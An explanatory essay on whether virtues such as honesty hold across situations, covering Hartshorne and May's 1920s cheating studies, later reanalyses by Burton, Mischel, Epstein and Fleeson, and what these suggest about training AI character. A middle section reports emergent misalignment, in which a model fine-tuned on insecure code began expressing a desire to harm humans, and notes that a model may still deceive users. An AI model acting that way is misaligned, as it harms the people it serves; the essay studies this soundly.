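# Is virtue consistent across situations? Human evidence and what it suggests about trained AI character

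## What would it mean for honesty to be consistent across situations?

Cross-situational consistency is the tendency to show a trait, such as honesty or courage, in many kinds of situations that call for it, including those that make it hard. Psychologists have measured it since the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. It interests philosophers because many theories of ethics since Aristotle treat a virtue as a trait that holds across situations. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a version of the same problem, because they can train a system to behave well on some tasks but need to know how it will behave on the rest.

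A hypothetical ten-year-old, Mara, faces four temptations in a week. On Monday the teacher leaves the room during a spelling test, and Mara can see a neighbour's answers. On Tuesday she finds a coin on the cloakroom floor. On Wednesday her father asks whether she has done her homework, and she has not. On Friday she keeps score in a card game she is losing. If she does not copy on Monday, how much can we infer about what she will do on the other three days?

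A single honest act tells us little about Mara's character. She may have known the answers, or feared that the teacher would come back. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character*, John Doris (2002) argues that behaviour is good evidence of a trait only if some of the situations are "diagnostic", meaning unfavourable enough that the person's disposition explains the behaviour better than the circumstances do. If nearly every child would hand in the coin with the teacher watching, Mara's handing it in reveals little about her. On his account, a person with a trait will show it in the relevant situations markedly more often than chance, though not every time.

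The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* notes that a single case of dishonesty need not mean that someone lacks a generally honest character. Yet a person who tells the truth to friends and regularly lies to parents and teachers does not have the virtue of honesty. Judging whether someone is honest requires seeing a pattern across many acts. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter from W. W. Norton, gives the statistical reason. A person's behaviour varies around an average from one occasion to the next, and over many occasions the variations tend to cancel out. Psychologists call this averaging "aggregation".

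### Three claims about character

The everyday idea of character bundles together several claims that can come apart. Doris calls the bundle "globalism" and divides it into three theses.

The first is *consistency*, the thesis that people who have a trait reliably show it across the varied situations that call for it, even those that favour the behaviour much less than others. If Mara's honesty is consistent, it covers the test, the coin, the homework and the card game, even when she is losing and nobody else is watching the score. The second, *stability*, is that people reliably show the trait each time nearly the same situation recurs. If Mara's honesty is stable, she leaves her neighbour's paper alone every Monday through the spring. The third, *evaluative integration*, is that having one good trait makes a person more likely to have others, and the same goes for bad traits. If that is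 true, Mara's honesty makes it more likely that she is also kind and brave.

Behaviour can be stable over time without being consistent across situations. Mara could leave her neighbour's paper alone every Monday and alter the card score every Friday for a year. Anyone who knew her well could predict both, but she would still not be honest across situations. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, describes a 1982 study of friendliness and conscientiousness by Walter Mischel and his colleague Peake, in which behaviour was highly stable when similar situations recurred but showed little consistency across different ones. Krahé adds that psychologists fought over consistency but never seriously disputed stability over time.

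Neither stability nor consistency implies integration. A child can tell the truth to everybody, every time, and enjoy using it to hurt people. Doris gives the example of a Nazi who can't be bribed to spare Jews because he never fails to act on his vile principles. Doris's integration thesis is only a claim about probabilities, so testing it takes many people and many traits. Aristotle held the much stronger view that a person must have every virtue of character to have any of them. One honest but cruel child would be a counterexample, though defenders of his view could reply that her honesty was not the perfected kind. Doris also takes a compromise from the philosopher Neera Badhwar, that virtues go together within one area of life but not across areas. That would explain how an upright public servant can be a faithless husband.

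A *global trait* is a disposition that is both consistent and stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) gives the example of temperance. A temperate person eats moderately at restaurants visit after visit, and is also moderate at home, at airports, alone, with friends, and about drink and sex. A *local trait* is a stable disposition that covers only one narrow kind of situation. Webber's names for these in *Virtue, character and situation* (2006) include "sailing-in-rough-weather-with-friends-courage" and, for children, being an "exam-cheat" or an "unattended-money-thief". Doris thinks that local traits are real and probably very fine-grained, so that someone may help every time in one situation and never in another that looks almost the same. He accepts a form of stability but rejects consistency and integration. His position is a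 form of *situationism*, the view that behaviour depends more on situations, and less on global traits, than we ordinarily suppose.

Webber objects to how situationists infer traits from behaviour. He thinks a trait is an inclination of a certain strength, which a stronger inclination can defeat. Mara may feel inclined to be honest at the card table but cheat because she wants even more to win. Her cheating then shows that her honesty is weak there, but does not show that she lacks it. Doris sees a similar difficulty in the case of a friendly person whose shyness always gets in the way, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who still calls that person friendly. Doris's rule seems better for predicting what someone will do, since an inclination that is always defeated never affects how they act. It may be the wrong rule for teaching, because strengthening an inclination that a child already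 has could be easier than creating one.

### Two ways to measure consistency

"Are children consistently honest?" can mean two things, and Krahé complains that the psychologists in the dispute did not always make clear which they meant. *Absolute consistency* means that a child behaves the same way in every situation. For a virtue such as honesty, the level matters too, so the child must be honest in every setting. *Rank-order consistency*, which Krahé calls relative consistency, means that the more honest child in one setting is also the more honest child in another. In the Norton chapter's example, almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative guest at the party will probably also be the most talkative person in the queue.

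The invented figures below show how far the two measures can diverge. Each child has twenty chances to cheat on school tests and twenty to cheat at card games, and the table shows how many times the child stays honest.

| Group | Child | Honest on tests (of 20) | Honest at games (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ada | 20 | 8 |
| A | Ben | 19 | 6 |
| A | Cleo | 18 | 4 |
| A | Dev | 17 | 2 |
| B | Ella | 20 | 19 |
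| B | Finn | 19 | 17 |
| B | Gita | 18 | 20 |
| B | Hugo | 17 | 18 |
| C | Ines | 18 | 18 |
| C | Jon | 2 | 2 |
| C | Kit | 20 | 6 |
| C | Lea | 9 | 20 |

Researchers usually measure the consistency of rank order with a rank correlation, which runs from 1 (the same order in both settings) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the order reversed). In Group A it is exactly 1, with Ada the most honest child in both settings and Dev the least. But all four children cheat in most of their games, so none of them is honest in the absolute sense. In Group B the rank correlation is exactly 0, because the small differences on tests don't predict the small differences at games. Yet every child in Group B is honest at least 17 times in 20 in both settings.

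Group C follows a case that Krahé describes in words, in which two of four people change a great deal between situations and the other two hardly change. Ines is dependably honest and Jon dependably cheats, while Kit and Lea change with the setting. The rank correlation of 0.2 therefore doesn't show that all four children are inconsistent. The group's average also hides the differences between them. It hardly moves, from 49 honest acts out of 80 on tests to 46 out of 80 at games, and Krahé warns that researchers have often used such steady averages as a sign of absolute consistency in individuals.

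The handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025) puts the correlation between children's honesty in any two of Hartshorne and May's situations at only around 0.20. This correlation measures how well a child's standing relative to other children in one situation predicts their standing in another. By itself, it doesn't show how many of the children were like Ines. Philosophers' idea of virtue is closer to the absolute measure, with a high level required, while psychologists' data are mostly correlations.

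The right measure depends on the decision. A teacher choosing a class treasurer needs only rank order, which shows who is most honest. But a teacher who leaves a cash box open needs to know whether any child will steal, which rank order doesn't show. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, phrases the rank-order question as "Does Jack always value Tradition more than Jane does?" and compares the orderings across contexts. An AI system could rank above its competitors in honesty in every context and still deceive its users often.

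Krahé mentions one more meaning of consistency, *coherence*. A person's behaviour is coherent if the way it varies between situations makes sense once we know how that person sees those situations. If Kit regards cheating at cards as part of the fun, his scores look less erratic.

### Consistency and transfer

Consistency in either sense describes an agent as it is now, whereas *transfer* is a change that training causes in situations the training did not cover. The two are easy to confuse, but a strong correlation between honesty on tests and honesty at games does not establish that a lesson about tests will also improve honesty at games.

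Teaching children to be honest on tests need not make them more honest at games, even if honesty in the two situations is correlated. Suppose Group A's ordering comes from home life, with Ada's parents the strictest and Dev's the most lax. A teacher who drills the class on not copying might bring every child to 20 out of 20 on tests without changing their behaviour at games, because the lesson did not affect the cause that the two behaviours share. If the lesson instead also added two honest games to each child's total, that would be transfer, but a correlation could not detect it because the order of the children at games would stay the same. To find out whether teaching spreads, researchers have to teach some children and not others, then observe both groups in a situation that the lesson did not cover.

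*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, provides both kinds of evidence. It first compares the company's models on a wide range of tests of good conduct, such as honesty and not exploiting loopholes. Models that did well on one test tended, weakly, to do well on others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.11. This is rank-order consistency, measured across models instead of children. But newer models may be better at most things, which could produce this pattern without any shared trait. The paper also reports an experiment with two models trained identically, except that 5% of one model's training consisted of health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. That model did better than the other on 17 of 19 tests outside health, which is evidence of transfer that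 correlations alone could not provide.

### How a language model acquires a character

A language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set in stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that in *pre-training*, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, computer code and web forums. Predicting a story well requires some grasp of the people in it. If a character is asked to recommend a friend for a job he secretly wants himself, a good continuation depends on what he wants and what he is likely to do about it. So the model learns to imitate a great many characters, with their typical traits and manner, which the paper calls *personas*.

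Pre-training alone does not yield a dependable assistant, so developers follow it with *post-training*, in which they give the model conversations between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want. *Fine-tuning* is the general term for further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mostly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from the many that the model learned in pre-training. They present this as a useful account but say they are unsure how complete it is.

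Fine-tuning can be broad or narrow. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried both on copies of a small model that had previously been trained only to be helpful. They fine-tuned each copy on 1,000 examples, half of which were ordinary helpful answers. The other half showed good responses to harmful requests. For the broad copies, these requests were of many kinds, from weapons to misinformation, while for each narrow copy they all came from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts.

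Narrow training sometimes has wide effects. *Emergent misalignment* is broadly bad behaviour that appears after narrow training on bad behaviour. In the best-known case, which Marks and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code and it began to express a desire to harm humans. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as "broad (yet uneven)" across the questions that testers put to a model. Del Pinal and colleagues report *emergent alignment*, broadly better behaviour after narrow training on good behaviour, in their narrow copies.

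Both phenomena are kinds of transfer, but they differ in how closely the new behaviour resembles the old. A model that learns to refuse requests for harassment and then also refuses requests about weapons has extended one habit to a similar case, much as a child might stop copying in spelling tests and then in arithmetic. The model that went from writing insecure code to talking of harming people seems to have acquired a different vice. In Doris's terms, that is closer to evaluative integration, in which bad traits come with other bad traits, than to the consistency of any single trait.

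Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet. If they fine-tune it on a few kinds of good conduct and that conduct improves, the model may have gained something like a global trait, or it may have gained only a local one. A local trait would be like a child's habit of never copying in spelling tests, which is very stable but doesn't predict the child's conduct in other situations. For about a century, psychologists and educators have measured whether children who are honest in one situation are also honest in others, and whether lessons in honesty change behaviour outside the classroom. Do their findings give any reason to expect that good behaviour trained into a model in a few settings will appear in others?

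## What did the 1920s studies of children's honesty find?

Hartshorne and May tested American schoolchildren as directors of a research project called the Character Education Inquiry. May was a psychologist. Hartshorne was a professor of religious education and, according to Biola University's *Hugh Hartshorne*, an ordained minister. Their sponsors were religious educators who had discussed for years how to judge the results of moral teaching but still had no objective way to do it.

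Fairchild (2006), in a doctoral thesis on the Inquiry and its influence, traces the project to a meeting in New York in January 1923, where twelve specialists in education and psychology recommended measuring children's conduct under controlled conditions. The Institute of Social and Religious Research and the Religious Education Association sponsored the work, and John D. Rockefeller paid for it. Hartshorne and May ran it from September 1924 at Teachers College, Columbia University, in a division headed by the psychologist Edward Thorndike.

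They published their results on honesty in *Studies in Deceit* (1928), the first of three volumes. Citing that volume, Fairchild reports that 10,865 pupils in 23 separate groups spent an average of four hours each on the tests. He also quotes a later historian, who counted more than 8,000 pupils from public schools and 2,500 from private ones over the whole five years. The two counts are close enough to summarize as "about 11,000 children".

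The investigators wanted pupils from grades three to twelve, about ages 8 to 18. Most of the groups with listed grades came from grades four to eight, so the findings are mainly about children of roughly 9 to 14. The groups came from places as varied as expensive private schools, a village school, an orphanage and schools in crowded immigrant districts.

### How the tests worked

A child who cheats successfully looks just like a child who knows the answers, so the investigators needed tests in which cheating left a trace that the child did not know about. They set ten requirements for these tests. For example, the situation should seem natural, arouse no suspicion, and put the child under no more moral strain than ordinary life does. The result should show clearly whether the child had cheated, and by how much. The investigators also wanted examiners to avoid deceiving the children, which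 is hard to reconcile with tests that worked only if the children were unaware of them. They admitted that no technique met all ten requirements.

Their test for *copying* failed. They gave neighbouring pupils two versions of a test that looked alike but had different right answers, so anyone who copied would write answers that were wrong for their own version. An examiner replaced the teacher, gave the instructions and then ignored the class, often behind a newspaper. The investigators tried this on some sixth-graders and two large university classes, then abandoned it because, even with a seating plan, they could not be sure who had copied and who had made mistakes. The Inquiry therefore has no usable results on the temptation Mara faced on Monday, when she could see her neighbour's spelling test.

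Another method, the *duplicating technique*, gave much clearer evidence. The children took a test, and the investigators secretly copied every paper. In a later lesson, the investigators returned the originals unmarked, with an answer key, and asked the children to score their own. If an answer differed from the copy, the child had changed or added it with the key in view. One of these tests had 120 items, each asking which of five words was closest in meaning to a word such as "blunt".

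To detect *peeping*, the investigators asked children to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. They calculated that the odds of solving one wooden block puzzle three times in a row without looking were 1 in 4,096, so a child who managed it had almost certainly peeped. But if all 10,865 pupils had tried the puzzle honestly, we would expect two or three to succeed by luck and be misjudged.

Children could also fake their scores on speed tests by adding work while supposedly correcting them (Hartshorne and May, 1927, in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, a collection of articles from the Inquiry). The investigators could detect this by "double testing", comparing a child's score when cheating was possible with the same child's score when it was not. Outside ordinary lessons, they created four chances to misreport results in athletic contests, two to cheat in party games and one to get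 forbidden help with schoolwork at home.

To test for *stealing*, an examiner gave each pupil a box of puzzles with a dime in it. The dime appeared to belong to a puzzle the examiner had shown the class but not asked anyone to solve. Each pupil then carried the box to a large container at the front of the room. The numbers on the boxes matched the seating plan, so the investigators could tell who had kept the dime. They wanted each child to feel that taking it meant stealing from a particular person or institution. It matters whether children saw the tests that way, and the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan later objected that some of the acts the Inquiry counted were not clear cases of dishonesty.

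To test for *lying*, the investigators asked children whether they had cheated on the other tests. The investigators already knew the answer, so they could easily spot a false denial. They also asked children about their own approved and disapproved conduct, which a child might lie about to look good. Those answers seem harder to score, because a child can sincerely believe she behaves better than she does.

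The tests offered 29 opportunities to cheat and three to steal, and included 46 questions that a child could answer falsely. Of the 29 opportunities to cheat, 22 were in classroom work and only one was at home. The investigators acknowledged this imbalance and said they had measured deception only in the types of situations they studied. They recorded what children did and left the question of why for separate study.

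### How well did one kind of deceit predict another?

Children behaved fairly consistently across tests of the same kind. A child who altered answers when given one answer key was quite likely to do it with another. They were much less consistent across different kinds of deceit. Later accounts put the average correlation between 0.20 and about 0.23. The average depends on which tests are included, so the second decimal place is not very meaningful.

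A correlation of 0.23 is a weak guide to one child's next act. Suppose that half of Mara's class is honest on a school test and half is honest at cards, and that we score each child simply as honest or dishonest. With a correlation of 0.23, about 62 of every 100 children who were honest on the test will be honest at cards, as will about 38 of every 100 who cheated on the test. Learning that Mara was honest on the test should therefore raise our estimate of the chance that she keeps an honest score on Friday from 50% to about 62%, which is still too low to justify leaving her in charge of the score.

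The calculation uses one act to predict one other act. Later psychologists reanalysed the Inquiry's data and argued that averages over many acts predict much better.

Some children were also far more consistent than the average suggests. Hartshorne and May looked for extreme cases and found 25 children in one group who had cheated, on average, at three out of every four chances across more than twenty tests. They found another 25 in a different group who had not cheated on any of ten tests. Because these children were chosen for being extreme, we can't tell from them how common such consistency was. But some of the Inquiry's pupils were like the invented Ines and Jon.

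The investigators also asked whether pupils become more consistent in their honesty with more schooling. They concluded that whatever consistency the pupils had came from experience before the fifth grade and did not materially increase between then and the eighth.

### What went with deceit?

Hartshorne and May found that children's age was not correlated with cheating with an answer sheet, and was only slightly correlated with cheating on speed tests. Most of the children were within a few years of each other in age, so this doesn't show that a six-year-old and an adult would behave alike.

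Intelligence mattered more. Fairchild lists a high correlation between intelligence and honesty among the Inquiry's main findings. The investigators thought intelligence helps a child form social ideas and make moral distinctions. A simpler possible explanation is that most of the tests were school tests, and a child who already knows the answers gains little by cheating. To separate the two explanations, we would want to know whether bright children were also more honest in party games or with the dime, where being good at schoolwork doesn't help.

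Deceit was more common among children from poorer homes and ran in families. The investigators compared this pattern to family resemblance in eye colour and thought that children inherit something like a low resistance to temptation. But siblings usually share a home as well as ancestry, so the resemblance alone does not show that the cause is hereditary. The Inquiry also reported differences by race and by the parents' country of birth, but these groups also differed in income, neighbourhood and schooling, and the comparisons cannot show which of those differences mattered.

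A child's classmates also mattered, and the best evidence for this comes from the Inquiry's work on moral knowledge, described below. Its findings on Sunday schools, clubs and progressive schools belong with the question of whether character education works.

Children cheated more when cheating was easier and less risky. *Time* reported a talk by May about tests on 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. When teachers watched so closely that cheating was almost impossible, 3% of the children still cheated. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the children who were willing to cheat did so. Honesty under close watch is therefore very weak evidence of how honest a child is. In the terms of *Character and Consistency*, that situation is not "diagnostic".

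The effect of supervision on the average level of cheating is not evidence against a general trait of honesty. A strict teacher could make every child in the room more honest without changing their rank order. Low correlations between tests, by contrast, mean that the rank order changes from one test to another.

### Did children who knew better behave better?

The Inquiry gave children written tests of moral knowledge to find out whether those who knew more about right and wrong cheated less. In one kind of test, children said whether something was their duty, such as reporting a pupil they saw cheating. In another, they said what they would do about everyday problems. In a third, they judged whether the person in each very short story had done right, done wrong, or done wrong but with an excuse.

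Two of these stories were about cheating. In one, Helen notices that nearly everyone in the class is cheating on a test, so she cheats too. In the other, John cheats on a test to help his class win a contest for high grades. Hartshorne and May compared the answers of 358 children with how those children behaved when they had a chance to cheat.

| Story | Child's verdict | Number of children | Share who cheated at least once |
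|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | Right | 10 | 50% |
| Helen | Wrong but excusable | 26 | 69% |
| Helen | Wrong | 322 | 73% |
| John | Right | 14 | 93% |
| John | Wrong but excusable | 45 | 67% |
| John | Wrong | 299 | 72% |

The 93% that the investigators highlighted comes from only 14 children, 13 of whom cheated. The rows with more children are more informative. Almost everyone said that Helen had done wrong, and nearly three-quarters of those who said so cheated on at least one test themselves. The ten children who approved of what Helen did cheated less often than the rest, but they are too few to support a conclusion.

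The correlations between knowledge and cheating were also weak. For cheating with an answer sheet, most correlations with the knowledge tests fell between −0.04 and −0.40, so children who knew more cheated somewhat less. For cheating on speed tests, they fell between −0.18 and +0.03. Hartshorne and May called the relation in individuals "nearly negligible". Fairchild writes that the Inquiry found no relationship at all between an individual's knowledge and conduct, but that claim is too strong for the answer-sheet results.

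Hartshorne and May then tried to build a better test. They picked out the questions that best separated 25 very deceptive children from 25 who had never cheated, and the two groups scored very differently on them. But the honest children came from a private school "of unusually fine moral tone" and the deceptive ones from an institution for children from broken homes, so the questions might have been measuring differences in upbringing. To check, they gave the same questions to the 25 most honest and 25 most dishonest of 500 children from one suburban community. This time the difference in knowledge was too small to rule out chance, though the groups differed greatly in how much they cheated.

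Classes that knew better, as measured by their average score on the everyday-problems test, cheated much less, but an individual pupil's score was only weakly related to cheating. Across 16 classes with 457 pupils in total, the correlation between a class's average score and its average amount of answer-sheet cheating was −0.80. For individual pupils on the same test, it was only −0.18.

Hartshorne and May argued that this gap needed a special explanation. If pupils had been assigned to classes at random, the correlation between class averages should have been about the same as the one between individuals, apart from chance. It was far larger, and holding intelligence constant only reduced it to −0.73. They concluded that something about each class was improving both its pupils' knowledge and their conduct, and suggested a shared tradition, the teacher or the school system. They warned that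 the adjusted figures were very unreliable, and for speed tests only one of the eight classroom correlations was significantly stronger than the matching correlation between individuals. Still, the result suggests that a child in an honest class may behave well because of the class. Hartshorne and May thought this kind of improvement could hardly count as growth in character, since the pupil had not connected knowledge and conduct in her own mind.

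### The doctrine of specificity

In *Studies in Deceit*, Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait, and that both are "specific functions of life situations". They called this view the *doctrine of specificity*. In a 1930 summary quoted by Fairchild, they wrote that a child's conduct depends more on the circumstances than on "any mysterious entity residing within the child". They said three things determine whether a child cheats: the nature of the situation, what the child has already learned in similar situations, and how aware she is of what her behaviour implies.

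This is less extreme than the slogan that honesty is a function of the situation, because what a child has learned and how well she understands what she is doing are facts about the child. On this account, two children in the same room with the same answer key may behave differently because they have different habits. Hartshorne and May denied that those habits add up to a single general honesty.

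The idea that habits are specific was already familiar at Teachers College from Thorndike's theory of learning. Thorndike held that practice at one task improves performance at another only to the extent that the two share *identical elements*. Learning to add helps with long multiplication, for instance, because long multiplication includes adding. This contradicted the many teachers who had defended subjects such as Latin as training for the mind in general. Applied to morals, the theory implies that a lesson about not copying in spelling could carry over to arithmetic, where the child sits in the same room near the same neighbour's paper, but would do little to make the child keep an honest score at cards.

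May made the connection himself at a conference in Chicago in February 1928, about two months before *Studies in Deceit* came out. "Habits are specific, and they transfer only to situations that have elements in common," he told an audience that mostly believed in building general traits. If so, teachers could not assume that honesty learned in one situation would carry over to another. William Kilpatrick, a philosopher who also taught at Teachers College, disagreed at the same conference. He wanted teachers to build honesty into children so that the right conduct would follow when it was needed.

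The low correlations do not show which of them was right, because May's claim was about transfer and the correlations measure only consistency. They could be low because honest habits do not spread, as May thought, or because nobody had taught these children in a way that would make them spread.

The correlations were also above zero, which both sides can explain. Believers in a weak general trait of honesty will say that it shows up a little in every test. Followers of Thorndike will say that the tests shared elements, such as an examiner who was not looking and a score the child wanted to improve. But Thorndike's theory gives no clear rule for what counts as an element. A spelling test and a card game seem quite different, yet both can be described as chances to get a better score by cheating. Unless researchers name the shared elements before they look at the results, they can explain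 almost any correlation this way.

Fairchild claims more than these results support when he writes that the Inquiry showed that moral instruction in the classroom would not carry over into the rest of a child's life. Hartshorne and May considered the implications of *Studies in Deceit* for moral education tentative, and said they had run no conclusive experiments on it. They did have good evidence that a child's honesty in one kind of situation only weakly predicted her honesty in another, and that knowing the right answer only weakly predicted whether she would be honest in either.

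## Is there a general honesty beneath the inconsistent acts?

In *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963), the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the correlations from Hartshorne and May's *Studies in Deceit* (1928). Two tests of honesty can correlate weakly because children behave differently in the two situations or because one of the tests is unreliable. Burton therefore concentrated on Hartshorne and May's more reliable tests.

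He used two statistical methods. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted total of the test scores, called the first component, that best captures the differences between children. If every test counts towards this total in the same direction, children who cheat more on one test tend to cheat more on the others. A *simplex* analysis checks whether the tests can be ordered along a line so that each correlates best with its neighbours and less with tests further away.

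Burton concluded that children have some general tendency to resist temptation across tests, but he agreed with Hartshorne and May that we can't sort children into the honest and the dishonest. He tried to explain why the tendency exists but is weak by describing two ways honesty might spread from one situation to another.

Honesty can spread from one situation to another because the two are similar. A child who has learned not to take biscuits from the tin at home will probably hesitate at her grandmother's tin, and will hesitate less in less familiar settings. This is close to Thorndike's theory of identical elements. Honesty can also spread through words and concepts. A parent may use the word "cheating" both for copying an answer on a spelling test and for altering the score in a card game. If the child has learned to feel bad about cheating, the word connects two situations that have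 little else in common. How far her honesty spreads will then depend partly on how the adults around her talk, so some children should be much more consistent than others.

Burton's second route offers an account of what two very different situations might share, which Thorndike's followers lacked. But it is a theory about learning, which correlations alone can't test. Having the right word is not enough, since most of the children who called Helen's cheating wrong also cheated. For the second route to work, a child has to apply the word to her own behavior while she is tempted.

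### How much generality is there?

*Sources of Variance in Behavioral Measures of Honesty in Temptation Situations* (Nelsen, Grinder and Mutterer, 1969) reports how 106 sixth-graders behaved in six temptation situations. The first components accounted for about 35–40% of the variance in the children's scores, which sounds like good evidence for a general trait of honesty.

The first component's share of the variance adds little to the average correlation. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. For six tests that correlate at 0.23, this is (1 + 5 × 0.23)/6, or 36%. Even six unrelated tests would give a first component of one-sixth, or 17%. Conversely, a first component of 35–40% implies an average correlation of at most 0.22–0.28. So anyone who thought the Inquiry's correlations were too low for a general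 trait has no reason to change their mind because of the 36%.

Nelsen and colleagues also divided the variance by source:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between children, over all six tasks | 15–26% |
| Differences between tasks, for all the children | 13–14% |
| Interaction of child and task, together with error | 60–71% |

The share for tasks is surprisingly small if we expect situations to matter more than people. Some tasks were more tempting than others for everybody, but those differences accounted for no more of the variance than differences between the children did. Most of the variance is in the last row, which combines error with interactions between child and task. Kit may reliably be honest on tests and cheat at cards, which is an interaction, or he may have cheated on Tuesday because he was tired, which the researcher would count as error. A researcher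 who observes each child only once in each task cannot separate the two. Some later psychologists tried to average this remainder away, while others looked for a pattern in it.

### What averaging can predict

The argument spread beyond honesty in 1968, when Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*. Mischel reviewed research on many traits and found that the correlation between personality test scores and behaviour seldom exceeded about 0.30. Behaviour in one situation predicted behaviour in a different one about as poorly. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variance in behaviour.

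Mischel complained in 1973 that people had "widely misunderstood" his book (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Many readers took it to mean that personality does not exist, but he had not claimed that individual differences were unimportant. He thought it wasteful to argue over whether the person or the situation matters more.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had been relying too much on single acts. One act is like a one-question exam, which a good student can easily fail and a poor student can pass by luck. He had people record their feelings and behaviour day after day. Their records from one day predicted those from another badly, but their average over many days predicted their average over other days well.

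The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If *k* tests correlate with one another at *r*, the reliability of their average is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Reliability here means the correlation we would expect between the average of *k* tests and the average of *k* new tests of the same sort. For ten tests that correlate with each other at 0.23, it is 2.3/3.07, or about 0.75. Influences on a single test, such as a friend's dare, tend to cancel out over ten tests, while anything that affects all ten remains in the average.

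But the accidents return when we try to predict one new act:

| Tests averaged | Correlation with the average of as many new tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The last column can never rise above 0.48, the square root of 0.23, however many tests we give. Suppose Mara's teacher ranks the class by average honesty on ten tests, and half the class will be honest in some new situation. About 67 of every 100 children in the more honest half of the ranking will be honest there, compared with 62 when we used a single earlier test. The ranking is very useful for predicting which pupils will cheat most over a whole year, but hardly better than one test for deciding whether to leave one pupil alone with the cash box for an afternoon.

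Epstein's reply therefore answers only part of Mischel's challenge. It shows that people differ reliably in their average behavior, but Mischel had doubted that we can predict what someone will do in a particular new situation. Epstein also averaged mostly over days. People repeat many of the same situations from day to day, so his averages are better evidence of temporal stability than of cross-situational consistency. Mischel and Peake found high stability but little consistency in the same students, which shows that people can be stable over time without being very consistent across situations.

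A reliable average may also measure something other than honesty, because the formula works for anything that ten tests have in common. If part of the 0.23 comes from ability at schoolwork, adding more school tests would make the average more reliable without making it a better measure of honesty.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a person's disposition stays fixed from one act to the next, but acts may change it. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which repeated cheating could lead people to cheat continuously. This was less likely when the researchers made it more obvious to people that they were acting in their own interest. Someone who cheats ten times in a row may therefore have started out only slightly more dishonest than other people.

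### Patterns that an average hides

Mischel then looked for patterns in the variation that Epstein had averaged out. He, Yuichi Shoda, Jack Wright and others observed children at a summer treatment camp and recorded how each child behaved each time one of a few kinds of event recurred, such as a peer teasing or approaching the child, or an adult giving a warning. One boy seldom became verbally aggressive when a peer teased him, while another child reacted differently.

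They described each child with a set of *if-then* statements: if a peer teases him, he shouts; if an adult warns him, he goes quiet. Another child might do the reverse. The two could have the same average level of aggression, so a psychologist who looked only at averages would miss the difference between them. If each child's pattern recurs week after week, that difference is not due to chance. It is part of the "interaction" that Nelsen and colleagues could not separate from error, and researchers can find it only by observing the same child in the same kind of situation many times.

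On this account, a child's behaviour should change with the situation, even if the child does not. This prediction depends on what counts as the same situation. Mischel and Shoda distinguish the features an observer would list, such as the place or the activity, from those that matter to the person. A man may respond defensively to criticism both at the office and at the bowling alley, although the two places have little else in common.

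Mara's week might look more orderly if we suppose that she is dishonest only when someone she loves might be disappointed in her. She would not copy her neighbour's spelling test and would hand in the coin, but she would lie to her father about the homework. We could also predict that she would lie about breaking her mother's favourite cup, which we could not predict from a list of local traits, each tied to one setting.

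As with Thorndike's shared elements, the theory can fail a test only if researchers name the important features in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports another complaint, from the psychologist John Johnson, that the theory mostly gives new names to beliefs, desires and abilities that common sense already uses to explain what people do. That seems fair as a criticism of the theory's vocabulary but not of the camp observations, since common sense doesn't tell us how stable a particular child's profile will be. But those observations were largely about aggression, so they aren't direct evidence that children's profiles of honesty are equally stable.

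William Fleeson, another psychologist, tried to keep what was right in both approaches. He describes a trait as a distribution of momentary *states*. A person is more or less truthful at any moment, and recording many moments would show how often she is at each level. Two people's distributions may overlap a great deal, because each is sometimes frank and sometimes evasive, but the one who is frank more often is more truthful in Fleeson's sense. A person's behaviour will vary from hour to hour, but her average over a week or so should be fairly steady and differ from other people's.

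To measure states, meaning how people act at a given moment, researchers ask them to report several times over days or weeks on what they have just been doing. In 2009, Fleeson and Gallagher compared such reports with questionnaires on five broad personality traits. The questionnaires correlated more strongly with the average of a person's reports (0.38 to 0.53) than with single reports (0.18 to 0.37).

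A high average can be a misleading sign of virtue, though. Someone who is never tempted to lie will have an excellent record, because an average gives no extra weight to moments of temptation, which Doris would call diagnostic.

### How consistent are honest adults?

Researchers applied Fleeson's approach to honesty in six studies with a total of 2,797 participants, published in the *European Journal of Personality* in 2025. They studied truthful communication, which they defined as a tendency to express one's beliefs accurately and without misleading anyone. They wrote a 15-item questionnaire to measure it as a trait and a shorter one to measure it as a state.

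In the largest set of daily reports, 181 people rated their truthfulness in conversations twice a day for three weeks. Of the variation in these ratings, 48% was within people, from one report to the next, and the rest was between people. Scores on a questionnaire that participants filled in at the start accounted for 27% of the variance in their average truthfulness.

Another of the six studies seems to contradict this. The researchers asked 199 people to remember up to ten situations in which they had a particular goal, such as avoiding blame, impressing someone or giving bad news. More than 90% of the variation in truthfulness was within people. They remembered being less truthful when they wanted to escape blame, a task or a conversation, and more truthful when they were explaining something or giving bad news.

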